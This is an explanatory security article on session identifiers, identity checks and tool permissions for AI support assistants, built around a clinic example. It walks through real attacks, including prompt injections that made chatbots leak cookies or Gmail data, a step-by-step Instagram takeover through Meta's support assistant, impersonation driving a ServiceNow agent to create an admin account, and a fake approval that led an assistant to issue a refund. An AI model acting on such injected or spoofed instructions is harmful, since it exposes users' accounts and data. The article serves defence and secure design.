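OWASP's current guidance also gives 585 years for these inputs and sets 64 bits as the minimum. Older copies of OWASP's *Session Management Cheat Sheet* give at least 292 years, half as long. The newer figure is right, because an attacker who never repeats a guess needs an average of (2^B + 1) / (S + 1) guesses to find one of S unchanging values, and for 100,000 sessions that is practically the same as 2^B / S. Halving is correct when there is only one such value, which will on average turn up halfway through the list.

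Even if guessing a valid identifier takes 585 years on average, an attacker has about a 1 in 585 chance of succeeding in the first year. A site can lower that chance by limiting how many invalid identifiers it accepts from one source, which reduces A, or by adding bits. Adding bits takes fewer resources, since each bit doubles the average time and needs almost no storage. OWASP recommends using the session identifiers that web frameworks generate. For developers who create their own, it recommends at least 128 bits from a cryptographically secure random number generator. In Python, `secrets.token_urlsafe(16)` generates an identifier with 128 random bits.

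B counts random bits, which may be far fewer than the identifier's length suggests. Karnes gives the example of 16-character identifiers that all begin with DECAFBAD. Sixteen random hexadecimal characters would hold 64 bits, but the first eight never change, so only 32 bits are random. An identifier made from Dana's patient number and login time would have the same problem. *MID-073*, guidance from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, advises that session identifiers be unrelated to any information about the user.

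A conversation identifier should also be long and random, so that people can't find other users' chats by guessing identifiers. The system still needs the ownership check, because someone who receives a forwarded link already has the identifier.

An attacker can also choose a session identifier instead of guessing one. In session fixation, as MDN explains, the attacker sends Dana a link to the real website with an invented session identifier in the address. If the site uses that identifier when Dana logs in, the attacker knows the identifier of her logged-in session. The site can prevent this by accepting session identifiers only from cookies and issuing a new one at every login. Developers can easily forget to issue a new one when the site has a chat window, because visitors often start chatting before they log in and the developer wants the conversation to continue. The conversation can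 keep its own identifier as long as the session gets a new one.

### Predictable identifiers in tool servers

An assistant may have back-end sessions in addition to the session in the user's browser. Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The assistant's application connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools. Until recently, the server could give each connection a session identifier and use it to route its responses.

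The security company JFrog found that oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to a C++ web framework, used poorly chosen session identifiers (*CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack*, 2025). When a client connected, the software created a session object and used the object's memory address as the identifier.

Computers often reuse a memory address once a program has released it, so an address is a risky session identifier even though it looks like a long arbitrary number. An attacker could open and close many sessions, record their identifiers, and wait for the server to give one of them to somebody else. The attack required network access to the server and a connection using HTTP with server-sent events, in which the server keeps a channel open to each client.

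The attacker could then send requests under the victim's session identifier, and the server would send the responses to the victim. JFrog demonstrated this with Claude. A user asked for an image-processing package, and Claude recommended one the attacker had chosen.

So the attack put false information into the victim's conversation, but it didn't deliver the victim's data to the attacker. At the clinic, Dana might see an appointment that doesn't exist. JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw as medium severity (6.8 out of 10). JFrog recommends session identifiers with at least 128 random bits. It also recommends that clients use unpredictable identifiers to match responses to their requests, and reject any response that doesn't match.

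A later flaw did let an attacker read the victim's data. According to *CVE-2026-33946 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), anyone who obtained a valid session identifier could take over the victim's stream of responses from servers built with MCP's official Ruby toolkit. Version 0.9.2 fixed this. *CVE-2026-33946*, from the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL), traces the flaw to the toolkit storing one stream for each session identifier without tying the session to a user. Adding random bits to the identifier would have made it harder to guess but would not have stopped an attacker who had found it in a log.

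Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* describes the missing check. The server records which user created each session. On every request, it identifies the user from the credential in the request's header and rejects the request if that user didn't create the session. MCP's security rules already prohibited servers from using sessions for authentication. The term "session identifier" suggests a login, but an MCP session identifier should have no more authority than a conversation identifier.

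MCP dropped these sessions in its July 2026 revision. Model Context Protocol's accompanying *Key Changes* (2026) says that servers that need to keep information between calls should create a handle, a reference to the stored information, and pass it as an ordinary tool argument. Servers that follow this revision have no MCP session identifier for an attacker to steal.

The handle could recreate the problem, though. Models normally write tool arguments, so a handle passes through the model's context, where a user or a malicious document may be able to extract or replace it. Suppose the clinic's booking tool creates the handle `booking-731` for Dana's half-finished appointment. If the server accepts that handle from anyone, another patient who learns it can open Dana's booking. The server has to check that the authenticated user owns the handle, as it would for a conversation.

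### Keeping the session identifier out of the model's context

A session identifier in the prompt is dangerous because the model can repeat anything in its context, and anyone who obtains the identifier could act as Dana. A patient number does little harm there if knowing it gives no access. A successful injection could make the model write the session identifier in an answer, put it in a web address, or send it to an outside service as a tool argument. Applications also copy the context into conversation histories and debugging logs, and send it to the model's provider, where anyone who can read a copy could find the identifier.

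When a session identifier reaches the model, it is usually by accident. For example, a developer may give a tool a `session_token` argument because the internal program behind it needs one. The application then has to show the model the token so that the model can fill in the argument. A tool may also fail and return an error message that contains the whole request, including the cookie, and the application passes that message to the model so that it can try again.

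The model has no use for the value in any case. Ordinary code can look up the session and pass the result straight to the tool:

```python
def run_tool(call, request):
    user = sessions.lookup(request.cookies["session"])
    if user is None:
        return {"error": "please log in"}
    return TOOLS[call.name](user=user, **call.input)
```

Here `call` holds what the model wrote, and `request` holds what the browser sent. The model never receives the cookie. If the model adds an argument called `user`, Python raises an error because the function would receive that argument twice. The developer should also remove cookies and authorisation headers from any error messages sent to the model.

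### Theft through the assistant's answers

Keeping the session identifier out of the model's context doesn't protect it if the assistant's answers can run code in the browser that stores it. Chat windows often display headings, links and images using HTML, the language of web pages, which can also contain scripts. If the page inserts the model's answer without removing or disabling any scripts in it, they run with the same access as the company's own code. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS).

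Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. In a single message of about 400 characters, the researchers asked about a laptop and told the model to answer in HTML that included a nonexistent image. When the image failed to load, other code in the HTML made the browser send its cookies to a server that the attacker controlled.

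At first this affected only the browser of the person who had typed the message, but Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history. The attacker could then ask to speak to a human, and when a support agent opened the chat, the agent's browser ran the same code and sent the agent's cookies.

Stealing a support agent's session is much worse than stealing a customer's, because agents can see many people's chats. Cybernews warns that an attacker could use an agent's stolen session cookie to enter the support platform without a password and read customers' active conversations, and possibly past ones. It doesn't report anyone doing this. Lenovo confirmed the XSS flaw and said it had fixed it.

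The first defence is to have the page treat the model's answer as text. The page can convert the characters that HTML uses for markup into harmless equivalents, then restore a few kinds of formatting, such as bold type and bullet points. The server should also mark the session cookie as HttpOnly, which stops scripts from reading it. The cookies in the Lenovo attack evidently lacked this setting, since a script read them.

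Some applications keep their login token outside cookies, where HttpOnly can't protect it. *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, a post on ferreiraklet's personal blog, describes a property-management assistant whose website stored a 30-day access token in the browser's localStorage, which any script on the same site can read. The website also converted a shorthand in the model's answers into HTML, including scripts.

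The businesses on that site had consecutive record numbers, and the function for editing a business didn't check who owned it. The researcher could therefore rename another customer's business, and chose a name that the website would turn into a script. When the customer later asked the assistant an everyday question about the business, the model repeated the name in its answer, and the script sent the customer's token to the researcher.

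The model followed no hidden instruction in the final step, and even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have given the name of the business. Checking ownership before allowing the edit, or displaying the answer safely, would have prevented the theft.

A script can use a session without reading its HttpOnly cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to the script's requests, so the script can fetch Dana's records from the server and send them elsewhere. OWASP notes that HttpOnly protects only the cookie's confidentiality.

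*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT that let a script act from inside the page. The security company Parameter made a public ChatGPT conversation that ran Parameter's code in the account of any logged-in user who opened the link. The code could list the user's conversations, read a private one and send parts of it to an outside server.

ChatGPT can display web pages that the model has written. As a precaution, it runs them in a sandbox, a frame that the browser treats as a separate website. The sandboxed page couldn't read the ChatGPT page around it, but could send it messages. A mathematics library on the outer page accepted one of those messages without checking the sender, and inserted the HTML it contained into the page. ChatGPT also restricted where scripts could come from, but YouTube was a permitted source, and the researchers found a way to make a YouTube address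 return a script of their choosing.

KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the script read the session token before fetching the conversations. OpenAI rated the report P1 for severity and fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026, two days before Goyal published it. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, puts the reward at $5,000 and calls that a bit low for such a serious flaw. Unlike the Lenovo attack, this one required several components to fail together. A good sandbox makes theft harder, and a company whose chat window only needs to show appointment times can avoid the problem by not displaying model-written web pages.

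### Memories and caches without an owner

One patient can also receive another's data when nobody has stolen anything. To save time and money, an application may keep a cache, a store of earlier results that it can reuse. Each entry has a key, the value under which the application files it and later finds it. Suppose the clinic's developer uses the question as the key:

```python
# Wrong: everyone who asks the same question shares an answer
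key = message

# Better: the patient number comes from the session
key = (session["patient_id"], message)
```

With the first version, Dana asks "when is my next appointment?" and the application stores "Tuesday 15 December at 9:40 with Dr Osei". The next patient who types the same question gets Dana's appointment. The application doesn't call the lookup tool, so the check inside the tool never runs. The developer may not notice the problem when testing with a single patient, because that patient always gets the right answer.

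Some caches for language models match questions by meaning, so "when do I next see the doctor?" also finds the answer to Dana's question. This makes a missing patient number more dangerous, because one patient can receive another's answer without using the same words. The application should select the current patient's entries first and search only those for similar questions.

The second key can still fail. If the application assigns the same empty patient number to all visitors who haven't logged in, they share one set of entries. If a parent has two children at the clinic, the key needs to include the child's record as well as the parent's account, or the parent may ask about one child and get an answer about the other. A parent may also lose the right to see a child's record while an old answer is still in the cache. The application should therefore check authorisation before it reads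 the cache, as it would before reading the database.

An assistant may save notes between conversations, for instance that a patient prefers morning appointments or takes a certain medicine, and add them to later prompts. If it stores the notes under a browser identifier, one patient's notes may be loaded for another who uses the same waiting-room tablet. If it stores them under a conversation identifier that it doesn't check, anyone who opens the conversation also gets the notes. The application should store them under the account identifier from the session and should not let the model choose whose notes to load.

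On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, reported a flaw involving a store that different ChatGPT accounts shared. The attacker neither stole nor guessed a session identifier, although some coverage, including *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026), made it sound like session theft.

ChatGPT runs code for a user in a container, an isolated environment for that user's task. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't communicate directly, but according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. That service let a container attach notes to a package, and containers belonging to any account could read them.

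The attacker left instructions in these notes, then got the victim to open a shared conversation or use a prompt that told ChatGPT to look there. ChatGPT carried out the instructions using the access the victim had already given it. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched data from the victim's Gmail and wrote it in the notes, where the attacker's session collected it. Meanwhile, the victim received a normal answer to an ordinary question.

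The attack combined an indirect prompt injection with a store that didn't separate one account's notes from another's. Containers had a good reason to share the packages but no need to read other accounts' notes. Restricting each note to the account that wrote it would have prevented the attacker from delivering the instructions or collecting the data by this route. OpenAI has shut down the service that Check Point identified.

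## How the system decides who is asking

The checks described so far compare a record with the logged-in user. But many people contact support because they can't log in, and others email, phone, or use a workplace chat program without going through the login page. The system has to identify them some other way. If it mistakes a stranger for Dana, the check will pass because both the record and the supposed user are patient 4417, and the tool will give Dana's appointments to the stranger.

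A developer could leave identification to the model by telling it, in the system prompt, to ask for a name and date of birth before looking anything up. Relatives, colleagues and anyone who has seen one of Dana's letters may know both. The result of the check would also exist only as text in the conversation, which the person asking partly writes. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes an email to a support assistant that contained a fake earlier reply from the company. The support system displayed the fake reply as a real approval, and the assistant went ahead with a $4,200 refund.

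Ordinary code should therefore check the right evidence of identity and store the result in the session, where the model can't change it.

### What a one-time code proves

When people can't log in, companies often send them a one-time code and ask them to type it back. Someone who returns the right code can read messages at the address that received it. This proves control of an account only if that address was already on file for the account. NIST's definition of an out-of-band secret, its term for this kind of code, fits this rule because the code goes to "a subscriber's device", and a subscriber is someone who already has an account.

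```python
# Wrong: the person asking chooses where the code goes
def send_code(username, email):
    send(email, new_code(username))

# Right: the code can only go to the address on file
def send_code(username):
    account = find_account(username)
    if account is not None:
        send(account.email_on_file, new_code(username))
    return {"message": "If this account exists, we have sent a code."}
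```

The right version has no `email` argument, so neither the user nor the model can send the code to a different address. Like the error message for conversations, its reply doesn't reveal whether the account exists.

A developer can easily miss the fault in the wrong version, because honest users type their own address and receive their code. To find it, a tester has to request a code at an address the account has never used.

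### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could carry out requests such as password resets. The company also began offering it to people who couldn't log in, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

Attackers used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, and NDTV's *Hackers Trick Meta's AI To Infiltrate Instagram Accounts* describe the method from videos that hackers and researchers had shared:

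1. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account holder's home.
2. They requested a password reset for the account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. They gave the account's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address, which they controlled.
4. The system sent a one-time code to the new address.
5. The attacker typed the code into the chat and received a link for resetting the password.
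6. They set a new password and logged in.

The code in step 4 proved only that the attacker could read their own email. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system should have rejected the request but failed to check that the address in it matched the one on the account.

Location was also weak evidence. In its March announcement, Meta described another AI system that had stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A VPN could have hidden the new location.

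Meta attributed the missing comparison to a bug in "a separate code path" and said the support tool had worked as intended. In *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* instead treats the incident as evidence that handing support to a chatbot is extremely risky. A threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compares such chatbots to human support staff, whom callers can also trick.

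Meta's explanation fits the method better. The attackers made a short, plain request that a customer who has lost access to an old email address might also make. Even a model better at detecting suspicious requests would have had little evidence to distinguish the two. But Meta had also let anyone who opened the chat request a reset link, and for accounts protected only by a password, the missing comparison seems to have been the main safeguard.

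The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. They date the breach to 17 April 2026 and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later.

The figure of 20,225 is more likely a maximum than a minimum, although some coverage, including this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, presents it as a minimum. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its figure of 37 people in that state an upper bound, because the accounts' owners may have made some of the logins. The company presumably counted the same way elsewhere. Meta didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had viewed, but they could have reached direct messages, dates of birth and contact details.

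Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks. It also cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users authenticate again. It promised to add the missing comparison before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### Two-factor protection and later takeovers

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the account lacked this protection. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video agreed, which is fairly good evidence because they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. Meta's claim also makes sense technically, since a new password doesn't give the attacker the owner's phone.

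Some victims disagree. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for examining the code of popular apps, lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication. CPO Magazine also mentions victims who said the attackers had bypassed it. Meta's count includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether accounts with it were also taken over.

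Some of these reports may come from owners who were alarmed by a password change but whose accounts were not taken over. An attacker could presumably have changed the password of a protected account without getting in, and Meta was also forcing password resets while it secured accounts. Neither would explain a case in which the owner actually lost the account.

It is also unclear when the attacks stopped. Meta's spokesperson said on Monday 1 June that the company had already fixed the issue. More users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, and members of Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Android Authority repeats a claim that Meta had removed only the button that opened the tool, and that attackers could still send requests to the programs behind it.

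If that is true, the first fix did little, because an attacker who sends requests directly doesn't need the button. But the claim came from a Telegram channel, and hackers were advertising stolen usernames on channels like it, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Meta confirmed that somebody had hacked the best-known victim, the Obama White House account, but disputes that attackers used this method.

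### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

An insecure connection between a chat program and an account can also let a stranger impersonate someone. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle internal requests, such as orders for new equipment. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so employees can file a support ticket without logging in to ServiceNow. For each message, ServiceNow must identify the program that sent it and the employee who wrote it.

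*Agentic AI security vulnerability*, by AppOmni, the security company that discovered the flaw CVE-2025-12420, describes failures in both checks. ServiceNow identified the program by a secret, much like a password, that the program sent with each message. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it used the same secret in every customer's system. Anyone who learned the secret from one system could use it on any other where those connections were active.

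ServiceNow identified the employee by an email address that the program supplied. It linked the sender to the account with that address and required no further proof. An outsider who had the shared secret could therefore write to the chatbot as any employee whose address they knew. The customer's login protections, including multi-factor authentication (which requires two or more proofs of identity), did not prevent this because the outsider never had to log in.

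Linking by email address can be reasonable if the program supplying the address has already authenticated the employee, as a company's Slack workspace does with its own login. But ServiceNow also has to verify that the message came from that workspace, and it can't do that with a secret shared by all customers.

AppOmni considers the impersonation alone a relatively small risk. An attacker could send a message to a human support worker in an administrator's name, but the reply would go to a web address the attacker didn't control. The danger came from AI agents that would act on such messages with the impersonated employee's permissions. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, used an agent that came with the product to create a new account with administrator rights.

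The agent asked for confirmation before making each change. Costello couldn't see these questions, but he waited a few seconds and sent an approval, and the agent went ahead. Asking the user to confirm can catch the model's misunderstandings, but it doesn't protect against an impostor, who will always say yes.

AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far and writes that it could give nearly unlimited access to everything an organisation stores. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official public record, is more restrained, stating that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user is entitled to do. ServiceNow itself supplied this record.

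The two descriptions are compatible because Costello impersonated an administrator, who is entitled to do almost anything. TechInformed recommends the narrower wording as the safest basis for companies assessing their exposure, which seems right as long as they consider what their most powerful user can do. AppOmni's "most severe" label is harder to defend, because the company sells protection for ServiceNow's AI agents and its demonstration depended on an unusually powerful agent that ServiceNow has since removed.

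ServiceNow scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system, as GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) shows.

ServiceNow says it has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the October 2025 patch, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no known exploitation in January 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, since Costello told TechInformed that the chatbot's conversation logs don't show whether somebody impersonated the user. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar internet address.

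AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secrets and removing the agent. AppOmni recommends that customers also require multi-factor authentication whenever someone links an outside chat account to a ServiceNow account. The impostor would then need both the employee's email address and the employee's second factor. AppOmni warns that selecting this option in the settings isn't enough, because the script that links the accounts must also contain code to run the check.

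### Misidentified senders in email and telephone support

Assistants that answer email or telephone calls have similar problems. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's article, published by the bug-bounty company Intigriti, draws on a talk that De Ceukelaire gave at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. The attacks it describes earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. The article doesn't include the companies' names or the number of assistants that resisted, so readers can't tell from it how common the flaws are.

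An email can carry several addresses that seem to identify its sender. One appears in the recipient's mail program, mail servers use another for delivery, and a third may receive the replies. If the mail system authenticates one address while the assistant uses a different one to look up the customer, an attacker can pass the check with their own address and still retrieve the victim's data. The assistant may then send its answer to the attacker. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe assistants that copied their replies to a recipient the attacker had added.

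A company can reject messages whose sender addresses don't match. A standard called DMARC partly automates this by requiring the domain of the visible address (the part after the @) to match a domain that passed authentication. But even a message that passes may not express the customer's wishes. For example, an out-of-office reply comes from the customer's mail server but may repeat a subject line that somebody else wrote. An assistant could mistake that line for a request from the customer.

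An assistant should treat the sender's address on an email as an unverified claim about who sent it. It can answer general questions by email. If an email asking about a patient's clinic appointments shows that patient's address as the sender, the assistant can send a link to the clinic's login page to the address in the patient's file. It should ignore any extra recipients or different reply address in the request.

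Callers can fake the number the company sees, so a match with the number on file is poor evidence of who is calling. Calling the customer back on that number is better, although criminals sometimes persuade phone companies to move a victim's number to their own SIM card. Some automated systems instead ask for a booking reference, a postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. Four digits have only 10,000 possible values, and according to the article, trying them one after another was enough to take over an account.

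### Why attempt limits must belong to the account

If a secret has N possible values, an attacker who tries n of them has an n/N chance of finding it. Three different guesses at a random six-digit code therefore have a three in a million chance of success.

| Secret | 3 guesses | 100 guesses | 3,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four digits of an ID number | 0.03% | 1% | 30% |
| Random six-digit code | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

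A limit of three guesses helps only if the attacker can't get more. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an assistant that counted failures separately for each spelling of an email address. The same address can be written in more than one way, so each new spelling gave the attacker three more guesses at the same account. Changing channels can have the same effect, because a telephone system may not count failed guesses made in the chat window.

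The article suggests that this trick is futile if the system generates a new code for each attempt. A new code does make the attack slower, and a stream of unexpected codes may alert the victim, but it barely changes the odds. The probability that at least one of n guesses matches a fresh random code is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ.

An attacker who makes 3,000 guesses at six-digit codes has a 0.2996% chance of guessing correctly if the system keeps replacing the code, and a 0.3000% chance if the code never changes. The system therefore has to limit the total number of guesses, whether or not it replaces the code.

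The system should first work out which account the person means, then count each failed identity check against that account, using one counter for chat, email and telephone. Requesting a new verification code should not reset the counter. The account lookup should also reject malformed addresses, because an attacker can craft one that alters a back-end request.

NIST's guidance allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account, according to Avatier, which sells identity software. With 100 guesses at a six-digit code, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into any one account. But an attacker who made 100 guesses on each of 20,000 accounts would expect to get into about two. A large site therefore also needs to limit how many accounts one source can try.

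If the clinic counts attempts by account, a stranger can use up Dana's attempts on purpose. The clinic can reduce the harm by temporarily suspending only account recovery, so that Dana can still log in with her password and use any session she already has open.

### Identity checks that run in code

At the clinic, the proof a person must give could depend on what they want to do:

| Request | Required proof |
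|---|---|
| See the opening hours | None |
| See their own appointments | A valid session |
| Change their email address or telephone number | A valid session and fresh authentication |
| Send their full record elsewhere | A valid session and fresh authentication |
| Recover their account | A code sent to a contact point on file, or a recovery code issued earlier |

Fresh authentication requires a logged-in user to prove their identity again shortly before a sensitive action. It protects Dana if someone steals her session cookie or sits down at her unlocked computer. It is especially important for changing an email address, because future recovery codes will go to the new address.

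The function that runs the assistant's tools can enforce this:

```python
SENSITIVE = {"change_email", "change_phone", "send_full_record"}

def run_tool(call, request):
    session = sessions.lookup(request.cookies["session"])
    if session is None:
        return {"error": "please log in"}
    if call.name in SENSITIVE:
        if not session.use_approval(call.name, call.input):
            return {"error": "please approve this on the confirmation page"}
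    return TOOLS[call.name](user=session.user, **call.input)
```

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to change her email address. The function finds no approval and rejects the call, so the application opens a confirmation page that shows the exact new address. Dana checks it and authenticates again, and the server stores an approval for that change alone. When the assistant repeats the call, `use_approval` confirms that the tool and its arguments match the approval and that Dana gave it less than five minutes ago, then deletes the approval so nobody can reuse it.

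Storing only the time of Dana's last authentication would be simpler, but an indirect prompt injection could then make the model send her full record to somebody else during those five minutes. The server would refuse that request if each approval were tied to the exact arguments of a call.

The confirmation page should be separate from the chat. ServiceNow's agent accepted approval through the same channel the impostor was using. This page instead requires a password, passkey or code that an impostor shouldn't have. Because the page is separate, the secrets Dana enters also stay out of the model's context and the conversation history.

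After Dana approves the change, the clinic can send a code to the new address to make sure she typed it correctly. It should also notify the old address, so that Dana has a chance to reverse the change if somebody else made it.

If Dana can't use her password, email or phone, she may still have a recovery code, which NIST defines as a secret issued to the account holder for recovering an account when they can no longer authenticate. If she has lost that too, the clinic can ask her to bring identification to the reception desk. A visit is inconvenient, and an online company may have no desk. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, so companies have a reason to automate the process. The assistant can safely explain the procedure and book the visit, but it should have no tool that changes the contact details of someone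 who hasn't logged in.

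## Whose permissions the tool call carries

Once the clinic knows that Dana is asking, its tool still has to present a credential to the system that holds the records. That credential limits what the tool can fetch if something else goes wrong. Suppose Dana is logged in as patient 4417, and a mistake or a prompt injection leads the model to write a tool call for patient 4418. Whether the call returns that patient's records depends on how the clinic built the lookup.

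The tool could use a service account that can read every patient's record, the same account with Quarkslab's comparison run first, or a delegated token for Dana. With a delegated token, the tool has no access of its own to patients' records. The records service, a program between the tool and the database, compares the token with the requested record.

| Event | Service account alone | Service account, check in the tool | Delegated token for Dana |
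|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes 4418 | Dana gets the row | The tool refuses | The records service refuses |
| A developer adds a tool and forgets the check | Every patient's data is exposed | Every patient's data is exposed | The records service still refuses |
| An attacker steals the credential | They can read every patient's records | They can read every patient's records | They can read Dana's appointments until the token expires |
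| Somebody reads the records service's log | It names the clinic's program | It names the clinic's program | It names Dana, and the assistant if the token does |

The delegated token moves the permission check from each tool to the records service, so a clinic with a dozen tools has to write it only once. But the clinic then needs a server that issues tokens and a records service that can verify them. A clinic with two short, well-tested lookup tools could reasonably choose the second design, as long as whoever adds a third tool remembers to include the check.

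### Slack assistants with more access than their users

Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month-long security test of two assistants that employees used through Slack. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped programmers. Beede works at Life360, which makes a location-sharing app for families.

Both assistants carried out requests through service accounts with too much access, instead of with the permissions of the employee who asked. Prompt injection also exposed part of a service account's credentials. Two assistants are too few to show how common this is, but both were in everyday use.

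In Slack threads with several participants, an assistant leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Delegated tokens would not necessarily prevent that, because if Alice asks a question in a thread that Bob can read, the assistant may fetch Alice's email with her own token and then post it in the thread. The application has to use the token of whoever wrote the current message and send private results only to that person.

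### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build assistants with a framework, a library that handles the exchange between the model and its tools. In a June 2026 audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for code that checks the values in each tool call before the tool runs.

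LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools the assistant has, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. By default, none of them decided whether a call with particular values should go ahead. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the permitted actions and the API key, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of customer and amount. The audit didn't cover any checks that Stripe's own servers may make.

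Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed tool call that stood in for a compromised model's output. The call was written to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system, and the account changed.

The lack of a default check is understandable, because a framework can't identify Dana as patient 4417 unless the developer supplies that fact. The audit reports no vulnerability in any of the products. The danger is that a developer may see that the framework checks arguments and assume it also checks permissions.

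Mellafe Zuvic proposes a gate called ScopeGate, ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools and checks every call in this order:

1. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. It refuses any restricted argument whose value is outside a permitted set.
3. For payments, it refuses an amount that isn't a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For actions that need protection against repetition, it requires a trusted key that identifies the request.
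5. It allows only calls that have passed every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

At the clinic, the permitted set for `patient_id` in Dana's session would contain only 4417, which makes the second stage equivalent to Quarkslab's first repair. The set has to come from the session or the clinic's staff, because if the model could add to it, an injection that changed the call could also expand the set to permit that call.

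ScopeGate refused the payout call that LangChain had run. It also refused all 48 hand-written attempts to bypass it, which used tricks such as invisible characters and misspelled tool names. These tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Checking whether NaN exceeds a ceiling always returns false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets NaN through.

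In a further test, a model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused its 29 unauthorised calls and allowed two harmless ones. The other nine attempts were malformed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the gate and the tests, so other people may find bugs that the tests missed, but the central rule is simple enough to inspect. The remaining risks are coding errors like the NaN bug and tools that someone connects without the gate.

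Such a gate may be most needed where companies use cheaper models, and a busy support chat is an obvious place to use one. In Mellafe Zuvic's related tests, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading models.

In a second audit, *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached the same conclusion about the defaults. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three had built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that adds such limits, but anyone can check this finding against the public code.

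They also built a small program that issues narrow tokens and checks them on each call. In a simulation, a compromised helper agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with a token for its task. Those figures largely follow from how they set up the simulation. The timing is more informative. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, far less than a model takes to respond, so speed is a poor reason to leave out the check.

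### Exchanging Dana's token for a narrower one

To use delegated tokens, the clinic has to turn Dana's login into a credential that the assistant can use for one purpose. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, has an extension for this. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a request that lets a program exchange one token for another at an authorisation server, the server that issues tokens.

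When Dana asks about appointments, the clinic's application could send the following request. Line breaks make it easier to read, and descriptions in parentheses replace the secret values:

```http
POST /token
Host: login.clinic.example
Authorization: Basic (the application's own credentials)

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=(Dana's token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
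&actor_token=(the assistant's token)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&audience=appointments-service
&scope=appointments:read
```

The subject is the person on whose behalf the program makes the request, here Dana. The actor is the program that will use the new token, the assistant. The audience is the service that should accept the token, and the scope lists what the token permits there. If the authorisation server agrees, it returns a signed token with contents such as these:

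```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.clinic.example",
  "aud": "appointments-service",
  "sub": "4417",
  "act": { "sub": "clinic-assistant" },
  "scope": "appointments:read",
  "exp": 1796461260
}
```
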